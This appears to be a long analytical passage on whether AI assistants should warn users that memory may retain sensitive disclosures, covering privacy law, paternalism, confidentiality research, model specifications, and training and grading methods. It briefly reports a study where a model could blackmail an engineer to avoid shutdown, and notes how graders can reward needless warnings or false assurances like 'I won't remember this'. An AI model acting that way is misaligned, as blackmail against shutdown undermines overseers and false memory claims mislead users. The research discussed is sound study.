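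Washington's My Health My Data Act is closer to the European approach. It requires a company to get consent before collecting more health data than it needs to provide the product or service the person requested. Drafting the email clearly falls within that limit. Remembering the diagnosis may also, depending on whether the person requested one email or an assistant that gets to know them.

The most recent changes to California's privacy regulations, which took effect on January 1, 2026, don't add a duty to warn users about memory. They introduced a notice requirement for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to, but remembering a diagnosis isn't such a decision.

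The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would relax parts of the GDPR. It would excuse some companies from giving Article 13 notices when they have good reason to think people already have the information, but only if their business isn't data-intensive, so AI assistants would hardly qualify. It would also add an exception to Article 9 for special-category data that remains in an AI system despite efforts to keep it out. A company would have to remove such data when it found it or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop the system from using it in its outputs. That exception fits a diagnosis in training data much better than one saved in an assistant's memory, because memory is meant to be used in outputs.

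### When telling someone a fact is paternalistic

Gerald Dworkin's entry on paternalism in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives a widely used definition with three conditions, all of which must hold. One person interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and because they believe it will be good for that person. If the assistant kept the diagnosis out of an email because the manager had no right to it, its reason wouldn't be paternalistic.

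A company can respond to a sensitive disclosure in ways that interfere to very different degrees.

| Approach | Example | What it does to the user's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | "Memory is on, so your diagnosis may carry over into later chats." | Adds a fact and leaves the options as they were |
| Nudging | The app preselects a temporary chat when it detects a diagnosis | Leaves every option open but makes one more likely |
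| Obstructing | The app won't send the message until the user removes the diagnosis | Removes an option or makes it costly |

A panel that holds a message back while the user reads it, as in the study of ten students, both informs people and puts a small obstacle in their way.

Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) distinguishes hard from soft paternalism. Hard paternalism overrides an adult's free and well-informed choice. Soft paternalism allows intervention only when the choice is substantially involuntary, for example because the person is badly misinformed, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. Feinberg doubted that the soft kind was paternalism at all, because it protects people from something they haven't really chosen.

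The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). If someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because they do not want to fall into the river. If there is time, the bystander should warn them and let them decide. Mill also accepted warning labels on poisons, reasoning that "the buyer cannot wish not to know" what the bottle contains.

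The user with the email is in a similar position if they don't know that memory is on. They've chosen to tell the assistant about the diagnosis, but they haven't chosen to have it reappear next month. A one-sentence warning gives them the information they are missing and leaves the decision to them. Even someone who rejects hard paternalism can accept such a warning.

Feinberg also thought that the more serious and irreversible the danger, the more certain we should be that a choice is voluntary before we decide not to interfere. Users can often undo a memory, at least in part, so the risk justifies a one-sentence warning in the reply much more easily than it justifies blocking the message.

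George Tsai argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that even giving someone good reasons can be paternalistic if it comes from distrust of their ability to find or weigh those reasons and crowds out their own thinking. A familiar case is a friend who explains the risks of a mortgage to an accountant. Whether a memory warning is paternalistic therefore depends partly on what the assistant already knows about the user. Someone who reviewed their memory page yesterday doesn't need the warning, and giving it anyway suggests that they can't manage their own affairs.

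A second warning that an assistant will remember a user's diagnosis is harder to justify than the first. A user who read the first warning and carried on would learn little from the second. It would mainly press them to reconsider, which makes it a nudge.

An assistant that refuses to store something, whatever its reason, interferes with the user more than one that warns and then does as the user asks. Under existing rules, Claude won't save a user's criminal history or immigration status even if the user asks. If the only reason were the user's own good, this would be hard paternalism, since it overrides an informed request. Anthropic could also defend the rules by citing the damage a breach would do or the risk of legal demands for the data.

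### The case against warning

A warning may be bad for users even if it respects their autonomy. Someone with bipolar disorder has probably spent years deciding whom to tell. They may find it condescending when software they have just asked for help with an email warns them about the risks of disclosure.

A warning can also make the subject seem shameful. Suppose the assistant says nothing when a user mentions hay fever but gives a privacy notice when they mention bipolar disorder. The user can infer that the assistant thinks people should hide bipolar disorder. The assistant may have good reason to treat the two illnesses differently, since employers do discriminate against people with psychiatric illnesses. But a user who is already ashamed could easily take the notice as a judgement rather than practical advice.

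A long memory warning could make an ordinary disclosure feel dangerous, and research on surveys offers some support for this concern. *Confidentiality Assurances in Surveys* (Singer, Hippler and Schwarz, 1992) found that elaborate promises of confidentiality could make people less willing to take part, and the promises seem to have led people to expect more threatening questions. An assistant could reduce the problem by using the same short wording for all health information ("health details you mention may carry over"), though it would then also have to warn users about minor conditions such as hay fever.

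Someone in distress may also take an immediate notice about data storage as a rebuff.

The most serious harm is that users who withhold information get less useful help. A user who has learned not to mention that they take lithium may ask which painkiller to take for a bad back, get a sensible general answer and never be warned about taking ibuprofen with lithium. This harm is also hard to detect because a company can't easily count the questions people stopped asking, though it can count how many people delete a memory after a warning.

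Better wording and timing can reduce some of these objections by making a warning less condescending, less disruptive and less likely to suggest that users should be ashamed. But even a clear, kind and accurate warning could persuade people to share less, and so they might get less help. How much help they would lose is an empirical question, and therapists have faced a version of it for decades.

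### Therapists and the limits of confidentiality

The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to discuss with clients the limits of confidentiality and the foreseeable uses of what clients tell them. Psychologists should do this at the outset, unless it isn't feasible or would be harmful, and again when circumstances change. For example, a therapist might explain that they may have to tell someone if the client is about to hurt another person.

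Psychologists have long worried that warning clients about the limits of confidentiality discourages the openness that therapy depends on. Experiments have given mixed results. In *Confidentiality* (Woods and McNamara, 1980), students spoke more openly in an interview when they were promised confidentiality than when they were told the interview wasn't confidential. Nowell and Spruill (1993) found that students were less willing to disclose when confidentiality had limits than when it was absolute. But Muehleman, Pickens and Robinson (1985) found little evidence that telling people about limits, risks and rights made them hold back. Students who volunteer for a study have less to lose than people who need treatment.

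Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) ran a larger trial, *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care*. They played 562 teenagers a recording of a visit to a doctor and asked them to imagine being the patient. Depending on the recording, the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with limits, or didn't mention it.

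Of the teenagers who heard either the complete or the limited promise, 47% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard neither. But honesty about the limits made them less willing to return. After the limited promise, 62% said they would go back to the doctor, compared with 72% after the complete one.

The harm may be much greater when the limit applies to the very thing someone is about to disclose. *Truth and Consequences* (Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues, 2003) describes a prevention study that began telling teenagers that its staff would act on reports of suicidal thoughts. The share who reported any fell from about 8% to about 1%. Differences between the groups could explain part of the drop, but it is very large. The teenagers who kept quiet may have been the ones the staff most needed to hear from.

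A memory warning should put people off less than these disclosures, because the limit on a therapist's confidentiality usually means that another person may find out, which is a bigger threat than the same assistant remembering something. But the therapist also promises to keep everything else private, and the trial with teenagers suggests that such a promise encourages people to talk. An assistant can't make a comparable promise, because the company keeps the chat and a court may order the company to hand it over.

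The professional rule on timing also suits AI assistants. A therapist explains the limits of confidentiality at the start, when the client is still deciding what to say, and doesn't interrupt a description of abuse to repeat them. An assistant could explain memory when someone first uses it and return to the subject only if something changes or the user mentions a new kind of sensitive information. People forget early notices, which makes this approach somewhat less effective, but it avoids the worst interruptions.

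### Does a warning shift responsibility to the user?

Another objection is that warnings make users responsible for a problem they are poorly placed to solve. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, Daniel Solove (2013) calls the approach in which companies give people notices and choices and leave them to protect themselves "privacy self-management". He argues that it fails even for careful, well-informed people because they deal with too many companies to manage each one. They also can't judge the harm from a single disclosure, because the harm often comes later, when someone combines that disclosure with others.

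Both problems apply to assistant memory. Each warning covers one detail, but the user needs to decide about the profile that background synthesis may build from many details.

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue more broadly against mandated disclosure, meaning laws that require companies to inform people before they make a choice. They say such laws usually fail because people don't read the disclosures, can't understand them or don't want to make the decision. Each new notice also competes with the others for people's attention. Lawmakers like disclosure anyway, because it costs the government little, offends few people and can take the place of rules that would work better. McDonald and Cranor estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) that an American internet user would need about 200 hours a year to read the policy of every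 site they visited.

Some of this criticism does not apply to memory warnings. A one-sentence warning about a diagnosis the user has just typed is much shorter and more relevant than a mortgage form. Ryan Calo argues in *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)* (2012) that critics have mostly shown that long written notices fail. He suggests that companies could instead inform people through their experience of the product, for example by showing them their own data. An assistant does roughly this when it shows the user the memory entry "User has bipolar disorder".

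A notice can also help users even if none of them act on it, because it may embarrass the company into changing the product. If ChatGPT had to announce each psychiatric diagnosis it saved, OpenAI would have a good reason to save fewer.

Neither reply deals with the worry about responsibility. A company that has warned its users can say that they knew the risk, and it may then feel less pressure to build safer defaults or make deletion work. In a 2024 report on ChatGPT, a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board rejected a version of this argument. It said that a company can't use a clause in its terms to make users responsible for what they type, because it should expect people to enter personal data. The same principle should apply to warnings. A user who shares a diagnosis after reading a warning is better informed, but the company still has to store it securely and delete it when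 asked.

Solove's more recent *Murky Consent* (2024) argues that most privacy consent is neither fully valid nor worthless, so it should give companies only limited permission, along with duties to avoid harming or surprising people. On this view, a memory warning can reasonably supplement a safe default but should not replace it.

The provider also has a conflict of interest. A better memory makes an assistant more useful, but it also makes it harder for users to leave for a competitor that knows nothing about them. Some providers also use conversations to choose ads. A provider therefore has reasons to warn rarely, or to describe memory so favorably that few people turn it off. It also has a reason to warn too much, because a record of warnings might help in a lawsuit.

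Disclosing a conflict of interest can make its effects worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive inflated their advice more than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. A company that warns its users might also feel free to remember more about them. This is only a possibility, because the experiment was about coins and individual advisers. Outsiders should still check what a company stores as well as whether it warns users.

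### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers already give their models some guidance on when to volunteer information and when not to. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, but the October 2025 version has no rule on warning users about memory. Its main privacy rule covers requests for information about other people, such as a mayor's personal phone number.

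The section on honesty provides the best support for a warning. OpenAI counts it as lying by omission if a model deliberately withholds information that would materially change what the user believes. The model should also be forthright about its capabilities and actions, "especially anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". A diagnosis that reappears in a planning session a month later would surprise many people. Another section allows the model to point out defaults that could interfere with the user's goals, and the user with the email has said they want to keep the diagnosis from their manager.

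This doesn't amount to a duty to warn. A model that doesn't know what the memory writer will do isn't deliberately hiding it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also explains that the Spec describes the model, not the entire product, and lists memory among the product's other features. The honesty rule is a default, so a company that builds an assistant on OpenAI's models can explicitly tell the model not to bring something up, as long as this follows OpenAI's usage policies.

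Other parts of the *Model Spec* discourage needless warnings. Models should avoid unrequested personal comments, condescension and excessive disclaimers. In one example of what not to do, a model tells a student to turn off the television before doing algebra. OpenAI also notes that asking for confirmation too often can teach people to approve everything automatically.

In another example, a model on a video call sees someone walk away from a pan on a lit stove. It should speak up only when dark smoke comes from the pan. Waiting for a visible sign is sensible for cooking, but an assistant's memory rarely gives one in time. The assistant may already have mentioned a user's diagnosis in front of their manager by the time anyone can see that it was kept. A memory warning has to come earlier, on weaker evidence, so it will more often be unnecessary.

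OpenAI's example of a good reply to a user who says they might kill themselves acknowledges how the user feels, suggests contacting someone they trust and gives crisis numbers, but doesn't mention data.

More recent changes lend support to arguments both for and against warnings. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced caveats and other phrasing that could interrupt a conversation. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI added a section to the *Model Spec* called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A plain statement of what memory can do would fit well under that heading.

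Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any rule the company might have written. Anthropic asks Claude to volunteer information the user would probably want, unless other considerations outweigh this, such as when the information isn't useful enough to mention. It also regards needless caveats and unrequested lectures as failures, and includes privacy among the values Claude should weigh. Even a business that builds a product on Claude can't direct it to help collect users' data illegally.

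A model following either document could reasonably give the user with the email one short warning or say nothing. Both companies ask their models to be forthright and to avoid fussing, but neither document specifies which matters more when someone mentions a diagnosis while memory is on.

OpenAI addresses the conflict of interest by barring its models from pursuing revenue for the company as a goal and committing to optimise their answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue. If it keeps that commitment, the fact that memory helps keep customers shouldn't lead a model to stay silent about it. But the commitment covers the model's answers, and people at the company still decide whether memory is on by default and whether to train the model to warn users about it.

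### A rule for deciding when to warn

An assistant could settle individual cases by comparing what a warning is likely to achieve with what it costs. It should warn when

R × U × N × H > I + A + L,

where

- R is the chance that the system will keep the information
- U is the chance that the user doesn't know this
- N is the chance that the notice helps, meaning that the user acts on it and the action works
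- H is the harm that this would avoid, averaged over everything that might happen
- I is the cost of the interruption
- A is the cost of lost attention to later warnings
- L is the cost of lost help, if the user holds back something the assistant needed.

The four terms on the left are multiplied because a warning is useless if any of them is zero. For example, it can't help someone whose chat won't be kept, who already knows what will be remembered, or who has no working control over it.

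The numbers in the table are illustrative and don't come from any study. One point is the annoyance of reading a single needless sentence.

| | Bipolar diagnosis | Suicidal disclosure | Dietary preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being kept (R) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance the user doesn't know (U) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance the notice helps (N) | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Harm avoided (H) | 100 | 200 | 1 |
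| **Expected benefit** | **8** | **8** | **0.08** |
| Interruption (I) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Lost attention (A) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lost help (L) | 2 | 100 | 0 |
| **Total cost** | **4** | **104** | **2** |
| Warn now? | Yes | No | No |

For the diagnosis, the benefit of a warning is twice the downside, so the assistant should warn the user, but only the first time. Once the user has read the warning, the chance that they don't know the assistant will remember it might fall to 5%. The benefit of repeating the warning would then be 0.8 points, well below the downside.

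The disclosure of suicidal thoughts is more sensitive than the diagnosis, but the assistant shouldn't mention memory when the person makes it. The table assumes a 1% chance that the warning makes the person stop talking, and that losing the conversation is 10,000 times as bad as reading a needless sentence. The warning would do more harm than good even if that chance were much smaller, as long as it was above 1 in 2,500.

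The assistant could return to the subject once the person is safe and calmer. If they are then twice as likely to act on the notice, and the harm from lost help falls to 5 points, the benefit would be 16 points and the total harm 9. A gentle mention would then be worthwhile. But the conversation may end before the assistant can raise it, which is a strong reason to keep such disclosures out of memory by default.

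Remembering a dietary preference carries 1 point of avoidable harm, and a notice would be justified only if that harm reached 25 points. For some people it might. A request for halal recipes could reveal a conversion that someone is hiding from their family. An assistant should decide whether to give notice using what it knows about the person's situation instead of a fixed list of topics.

This calculation assumes that the assistant has correctly recognised the disclosure. If only some of its warnings are correct, the benefit shrinks in proportion, but every warning still burdens the user. Suppose a false alarm has the same overall downside as a correct warning, because it loses more attention but less help. Warnings about diagnoses would then be worthwhile only if more than half of them were correct. In the earlier example based on donated ChatGPT data, a detector would meet this threshold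 if it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages, but not if it wrongly flagged 1%.

The rule is based only on harm, so it also leaves out the argument from consent. If people have a right to know that an assistant remembers what they say, the company owes everyone one clear explanation, including people who will only discuss recipes. The rule is better suited to deciding what to say after that explanation.

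Companies would have to estimate these numbers, and those that benefit from memory have a conflict of interest. They could easily assume that their users already know about the memory feature, or exaggerate how much help users would lose by being careful. They should publish their estimates so that outsiders can compare them with what users know and do.

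## Training a model to warn

To train a model to warn users about what it will remember, a company would write a rule for when to warn, turn it into example conversations, train the model to imitate them, and then reward its best replies to new conversations. After release, the company would also send the model the account's memory settings with each chat. Researchers have mostly studied related tasks, such as training a model not to reveal private information to the wrong person, so the evidence for memory warnings is indirect.

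### The rule and the example pairs

A rule that covers the email might read: "If memory can draw on this chat and the user reveals something that could harm or embarrass them elsewhere, mention once, in a sentence, that it may be remembered. Don't promise that anything will be forgotten unless the settings guarantee it."

In its account of how it writes the *Model Spec*, OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, which they can. Some defaults, such as tone, can shift in response to hints, while others, such as truthfulness, change only on explicit instruction. Turning off memory warnings should probably require an explicit instruction too. A user could say "Stop telling me about memory", but the model wouldn't drop the warnings just because the user seemed impatient.

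OpenAI illustrates its rules with good and bad replies to the same prompt. When someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the good reply provides it and the bad reply starts by questioning the ethics of the business. For memory warnings, the prompts should also come in pairs, differing in only one way.

In one pair of examples, the user sends the same email request, which includes a diagnosis, in two chats. A good reply contains the draft and a one-sentence warning in a regular chat with memory on, but only the draft in a temporary chat. Because the messages are identical, the model has to use the settings to get both right.

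In the novel pair, memory is on for both messages. In the first, the user asks for an email written as themselves, and in the second, they ask for the same email written as a character in their novel. Only the first calls for a warning, so the model has to determine whether the diagnosis belongs to a real person.

The table shows which habits would produce the right replies to both halves of each pair.

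| What the model has learned | Settings pair | Novel pair |
|---|---|---|
| Always warn | Wrong | Wrong |
| Never warn | Wrong | Wrong |
| Warn at the word "bipolar" | Wrong | Wrong |
| Warn whenever memory is on | Right | Wrong |
| Warn about any real person's diagnosis | Wrong | Right |
| Warn about a real person's diagnosis when memory is on | Right | Right |

Training examples shouldn't teach the model to pry. None of the disabled people Taheri and colleagues interviewed wanted an assistant to ask about disability. If a user says only that mornings are hard, the assistant shouldn't ask why just to decide whether to warn them.

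### Imitating good replies

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to make it more likely to produce the replies in their examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that the content of those replies matters a great deal. They tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also explained the model's values and reasoning, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

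The researchers produced these better replies by giving the model extra instructions, which they deleted before training. A company could do the same with its rule about memory. But it would have to leave the account's settings in the examples, or the model would learn to warn without checking them.

A one-sentence warning has little room for reasons. Developers could put the reasons in separate training conversations, such as one where a user asks whether to mention a friend's illness in a shared calendar. Kutasov and colleagues took a similar approach, training a model on conversations in which it advised users facing ethical dilemmas. This worked as well as training on 28 times as much data about dilemmas like those in the test. The approach might not work as well for privacy, which they didn't test separately.

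### Scoring the model's own replies

After this stage, developers usually have the model write its own replies and train it towards the better ones. In preference training, a person or another model picks the better of two replies. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Reinforcement learning can improve privacy decisions with little data. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan et al. (2025) used about 700 synthetic examples. The training greatly reduced inappropriate disclosures without making the models worse at their tasks, and the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a separate benchmark with human annotations.

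*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used a grader that checked replies for required or forbidden strings. String matching would be a poor way to grade memory warnings. A grader that looked for "memory is on" would reward the phrase even in a temporary chat, and would miss a good warning that was worded differently.

Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, designed a reward that stops a model from trading privacy for helpfulness. If L is the share of sensitive details that a reply reveals and H is its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, the reward is

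- b₂ + (1 − b₂)H^β if L = 0
- −min(L^α + H^β + b₁, 1) if L > 0

where α is below 1, β is above 1, and b₁ and b₂ are constants. A reply that reveals anything sensitive gets a negative score, however helpful it is. Small leaks also cost more than their size suggests. For example, if α were 0.5, revealing one detail in 25 would count as 0.2 rather than 0.04. A reply that reveals nothing still has to be helpful to score well, which discourages excessive caution. In tests on four small models, this training reduced leakage by up to 12.32% while helpfulness stayed about the same.

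A grader for memory warnings could penalize false statements the way PrivAct penalizes leaks. If the model wrote an excellent email but added "I won't remember this" while background synthesis was on, the reply would still get a negative score.

The grader also needs data on what people consider a good warning. Tamber and colleagues had 599 people compare replies and mark each one for revealing private information or leaving out something relevant. When their grader scored a new reply, it was given people's labels and explanations for two other replies to the same prompt. Small models trained with this grader made decisions closer to people's privacy norms.

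Annotators found it harder to agree about omissions than about leaks. Two annotators gave the same answer about omissions 76% of the time, but this was only slightly better than chance because they marked so few replies as omitting anything. They also hadn't seen the full set of emails and memories behind the replies. Anyone labelling missing memory warnings should therefore see the account's settings, because leaving out a warning is a mistake in a regular chat but not in a temporary one.

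A grader should read the whole reply instead of just checking for a warning. *MedPRESS* (2026), a benchmark in which patients press a model to approve unsafe plans, found that many unsafe answers included cautious language but still gave the patient a way to go ahead. An assistant could similarly warn that a user's diagnosis may carry over into later conversations, then contradict the warning by adding, "But don't worry, this stays between us."

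### Warnings everywhere or nowhere

Suppose the grader gives h points for a correct warning, takes away f points for a false alarm and takes away m points for a missed warning. If the model thinks a warning is due with probability p, it will score better on average by warning when

p > f / (f + h + m).

If false alarms carry no penalty, the threshold on the right-hand side is zero, so the model should warn whenever a warning has any chance of being due. If the grader penalises false alarms but gives no points for correct warnings and ignores missed ones, the threshold is 1, and the model should never warn. With the illustrative penalties used earlier for the diagnosis, the threshold is one half.

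A company could easily train a model that always warns or one that never does. For example, a safety team might have its grader check only whether a reply contains a warning, which would reward needless warnings. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for questions people ask chatbots, is meant to avoid this by giving full marks for including a disclaimer where the answer needs one and for leaving it out where it doesn't. But its description of a failing answer mentions only missing disclaimers, so a grader could still pass answers with needless ones.

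Training on user ratings would push the model towards not warning. Users can object to a needless warning immediately, but they won't notice a missing one until the diagnosis turns up weeks later, when they have probably already rated the email highly.

Users may even reward the assistant for bringing up private details. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), memory improved the assistant's replies in simulated conversations but also increased leakage, because the assistant repeated remembered details and users confirmed them or let them pass. A small pilot with people suggested the same pattern. A grader that scored only answer quality could therefore reward the assistant for repeating private details.

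If about 0.6% of training messages call for a warning, the rate in the donated ChatGPT data, a model that never warns is right about 99.4% of the time. Developers could add many more sensitive messages, but the model might then learn to overestimate how common they are.

One solution is to score the model on both missed and unnecessary warnings and multiply the scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner combined several benchmark scores using a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A company could multiply the share of needed warnings that the model gives by the share of harmless messages that it answers without a warning, then take the square root. A model that always or never warned would score zero.

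But this score wouldn't penalise false alarms enough. For a model that catches 90% of sensitive messages, reducing false alarms from 5% of harmless messages to 0.1% would raise the score only from 0.92 to 0.95. In the donated data, the same change would raise the share of warnings that were correct from about one in ten to five in six. The training score should give extra weight to harmless messages because they are much more common than sensitive ones.

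According to the summary of CIMemories in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), models told to be careful about privacy tended to share everything or nothing instead of judging each detail. Similarly, a model told to "warn about sensitive information" could warn about everything or nothing.

### How medical disclaimers disappeared

Models can almost entirely stop giving a caution, as happened with medical disclaimers. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 the same 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted explicit statements that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice.

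| Year of release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and models from the same year could differ widely. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. But disclaimers also disappeared over successive versions of the same model. When the researchers asked about mammogram images, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o gave disclaimers 11.7% of the time, the August version 1.7% and the November version never.

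Even when disclaimers were common, they didn't always appear where people needed them. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions. If memory warnings followed that pattern, a user might get one after mentioning bipolar disorder but not after asking about lithium and ibuprofen.

Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why disclaimers declined, because companies don't publish enough about how they train their models. Training that penalised annoying replies could have caused the decline. Companies might also have decided that better models needed fewer disclaimers. On medical images, the more accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers, which fits the second explanation but doesn't establish it.

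Newer models still rarely give disclaimers, but they usually tell people to seek help. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. Only 11% of the answers said the model wasn't qualified, and for 21 of the models, the figure was under 2%. But 85% advised consulting a professional, which Sharma and colleagues hadn't counted as a disclaimer. The two studies used different questions and methods, so the 11% doesn't mean disclaimers are coming back.

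Advice to see a professional may have lasted through later training because it gives people something to do. If so, a memory warning that suggests a useful action is more likely to last than a general statement about how the system works.

### Settings that change

A model trained on one version of a product will keep describing that version after the product changes, as in the earlier example of Copilot's memory setting. Training should instead teach the model to rely on the instructions it receives with each chat. According to *PersistBench* (2026), those instructions often already include what the assistant remembers, so they could include its memory settings too.

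Besides the basic settings, the instructions could specify whether background synthesis can read the chat and whether the user has already seen a warning. During training, developers could vary these facts at random and invent products with unfamiliar rules. If one invented product added information from temporary chats to memory, the model would have to mention this, whatever it had learned about ChatGPT.

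Some evidence supports varying the instructions. When Kutasov and colleagues added unnecessary tools and more varied instructions to some of their training conversations, the model improved faster on tests that looked quite different from those conversations. The tests concerned ethical dilemmas rather than memory, but training a model on many combinations of memory settings should also make it less likely to memorise one of them.

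Accurate instructions still don't guarantee consistent behaviour. In CIMemories, GPT-5's rate of privacy violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompt five times. The model revealed different details on different runs. An assistant could be just as inconsistent about warnings, telling the user it will remember the diagnosis in one chat and saying nothing in another with the same settings.

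During a long chat, the user may change a setting, which makes the original instructions false. A model may also follow instructions less closely when dozens of messages separate them from the latest request. Private details tend to come late in long chats, so the app should send the current settings with each message, not just at the start.

### Does the training carry over?

Developers can't write a training example for everything a user might disclose. They might cover illness, debt and divorce, then find that the model gives no warning when a user mentions a secret job search.

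Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on scenarios like those in their test improved the test result but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Training on ethical advice, or on documents and stories about how Claude should behave, carried over better. The benefits of the documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

They do consider direct training sensible for some narrow problems, such as a specific trick for getting around a model's rules. Memory warnings are narrow in one way, because the model only has to add a sentence. But the situations that call for a warning are extremely varied, so direct training alone probably won't be enough.

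Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also works at Anthropic, which had already adopted the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*. Those methods can still be better than the alternatives, but a company shouldn't assume that a model with a generally considerate character will mention memory.

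Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure in small models, including privacy violations. When the agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once, their methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements didn't carry over when the agents worked on only one benchmark. For memory warnings, developers should therefore train on different products, topics and styles of conversation, not just many versions of the email.

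Later training can also undo privacy habits. *Privacy Collapse* paired each of 3,000 requests to an office assistant with two good replies. In one, the assistant used emails and files without asking, and in the other it asked for permission first. Models trained to act without asking lost an average of 70% of their accuracy on PrivacyLens, while models trained to ask lost less than 1.5%. The examples contained no privacy violations, but the models seem to have learned that being helpful meant using whatever information they could reach.

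Training on emotional conversations reduced two models' accuracy on PrivacyLens by 20% and 24%, but their scores on ordinary safety and ability tests hardly changed. These experiments measured whether models kept information private, not whether they warned anyone. Still, a company that made its assistant warmer or more proactive could weaken its memory warnings without noticing.

### Trained habits and product code

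A company can put some or all of the warning in the product's code instead of training the model to give it. Microsoft Research's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes both a small checking module that developers can add to an agent and training that improves the model's own reasoning about privacy.

Cheng and colleagues favour training. They argue that external checks often suit only the situations their designers anticipated, and that a system which analyses privacy step by step can expose sensitive details in its intermediate reasoning. The panel that Hadi Nezhad and colleagues tested had the first weakness, because it checked only for certain identifiers and would have missed the bipolar diagnosis.

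But their argument is about judgements that depend on context, and much of a memory warning requires no such judgement. For example, code can look up whether memory is on. The table divides the work accordingly.

| Part of the task | Better choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising that "my lithium" reveals a diagnosis | Trained model | It depends on the rest of the conversation |
| Checking whether the system can keep it | Code | The account's settings contain the answer |
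| Limiting repeated warnings | Code | It can count warnings across chats |
| Waiting while someone is in distress | Trained model | It takes judgement about the person's state |
| Explaining what a control does | Code | The company can check fixed wording in advance |
| Answering follow-up questions | Trained model, with current facts from the code | People can ask almost anything |
| Deleting an entry or moving to a temporary chat | Code | The action has to happen, and the user needs confirmation |

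Code can also enforce a user's choice, whereas the model can only describe it. Jarin and colleagues suggest requiring consent, a password or a PIN before an assistant can use high-risk memories. If the user had chosen a PIN, the assistant couldn't mention the diagnosis in front of the manager without it, even if the assistant misjudged the situation.

With the work divided this way, a company that changes how its temporary chats behave can update the notice in the same release without retraining the model.

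## Testing whether the warnings work

A company that has trained a model to warn users still has to test whether they get true warnings when they need them. Testers can see immediately whether the assistant warned a user that it would remember a diagnosis, but they may need weeks to find out whether the warning was true, because that depends on what the system keeps.

### Six things to measure

| Measure | What testers record |
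|---|---|
| Missed disclosures | Sensitive details that the system kept without a warning |
| False alarms | Warnings when nothing was sensitive or nothing would have been kept |
| Truth | Whether each statement about memory matches what the system did |
| Timing | How many messages passed before the warning, and what the user could still prevent |
| Tone | How people who have faced the same situation rate the wording |
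| Effect | What users understand, disclose and do afterwards |

A model can do well on the first two measures and still mislead people. Suppose it warns about 95 of every 100 sensitive disclosures and gives only one needless warning per 1,000 harmless messages, but each warning ends with "Delete this chat and it will be gone". If a user mentions a diagnosis and then deletes the chat, the diagnosis may still be in the assistant's saved memory. This model would score very well on a test that checked only whether a warning appeared. Such a test might even count "Don't worry, I won't remember that" as a warning, since the sentence mentions memory.

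The first two measures also depend on the account's memory settings, so testers can't label the right answer from the user's message alone.

### What existing benchmarks cover

No published benchmark appears to test whether assistants give memory warnings unprompted. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) lists the responsibilities of a memory system and shows which of them its ten benchmarks test. One responsibility is to ask for approval before keeping something if the user has set a rule requiring it, but none of the benchmarks tests this. A benchmark that did would still leave out users who have never set a rule, who most need a warning.

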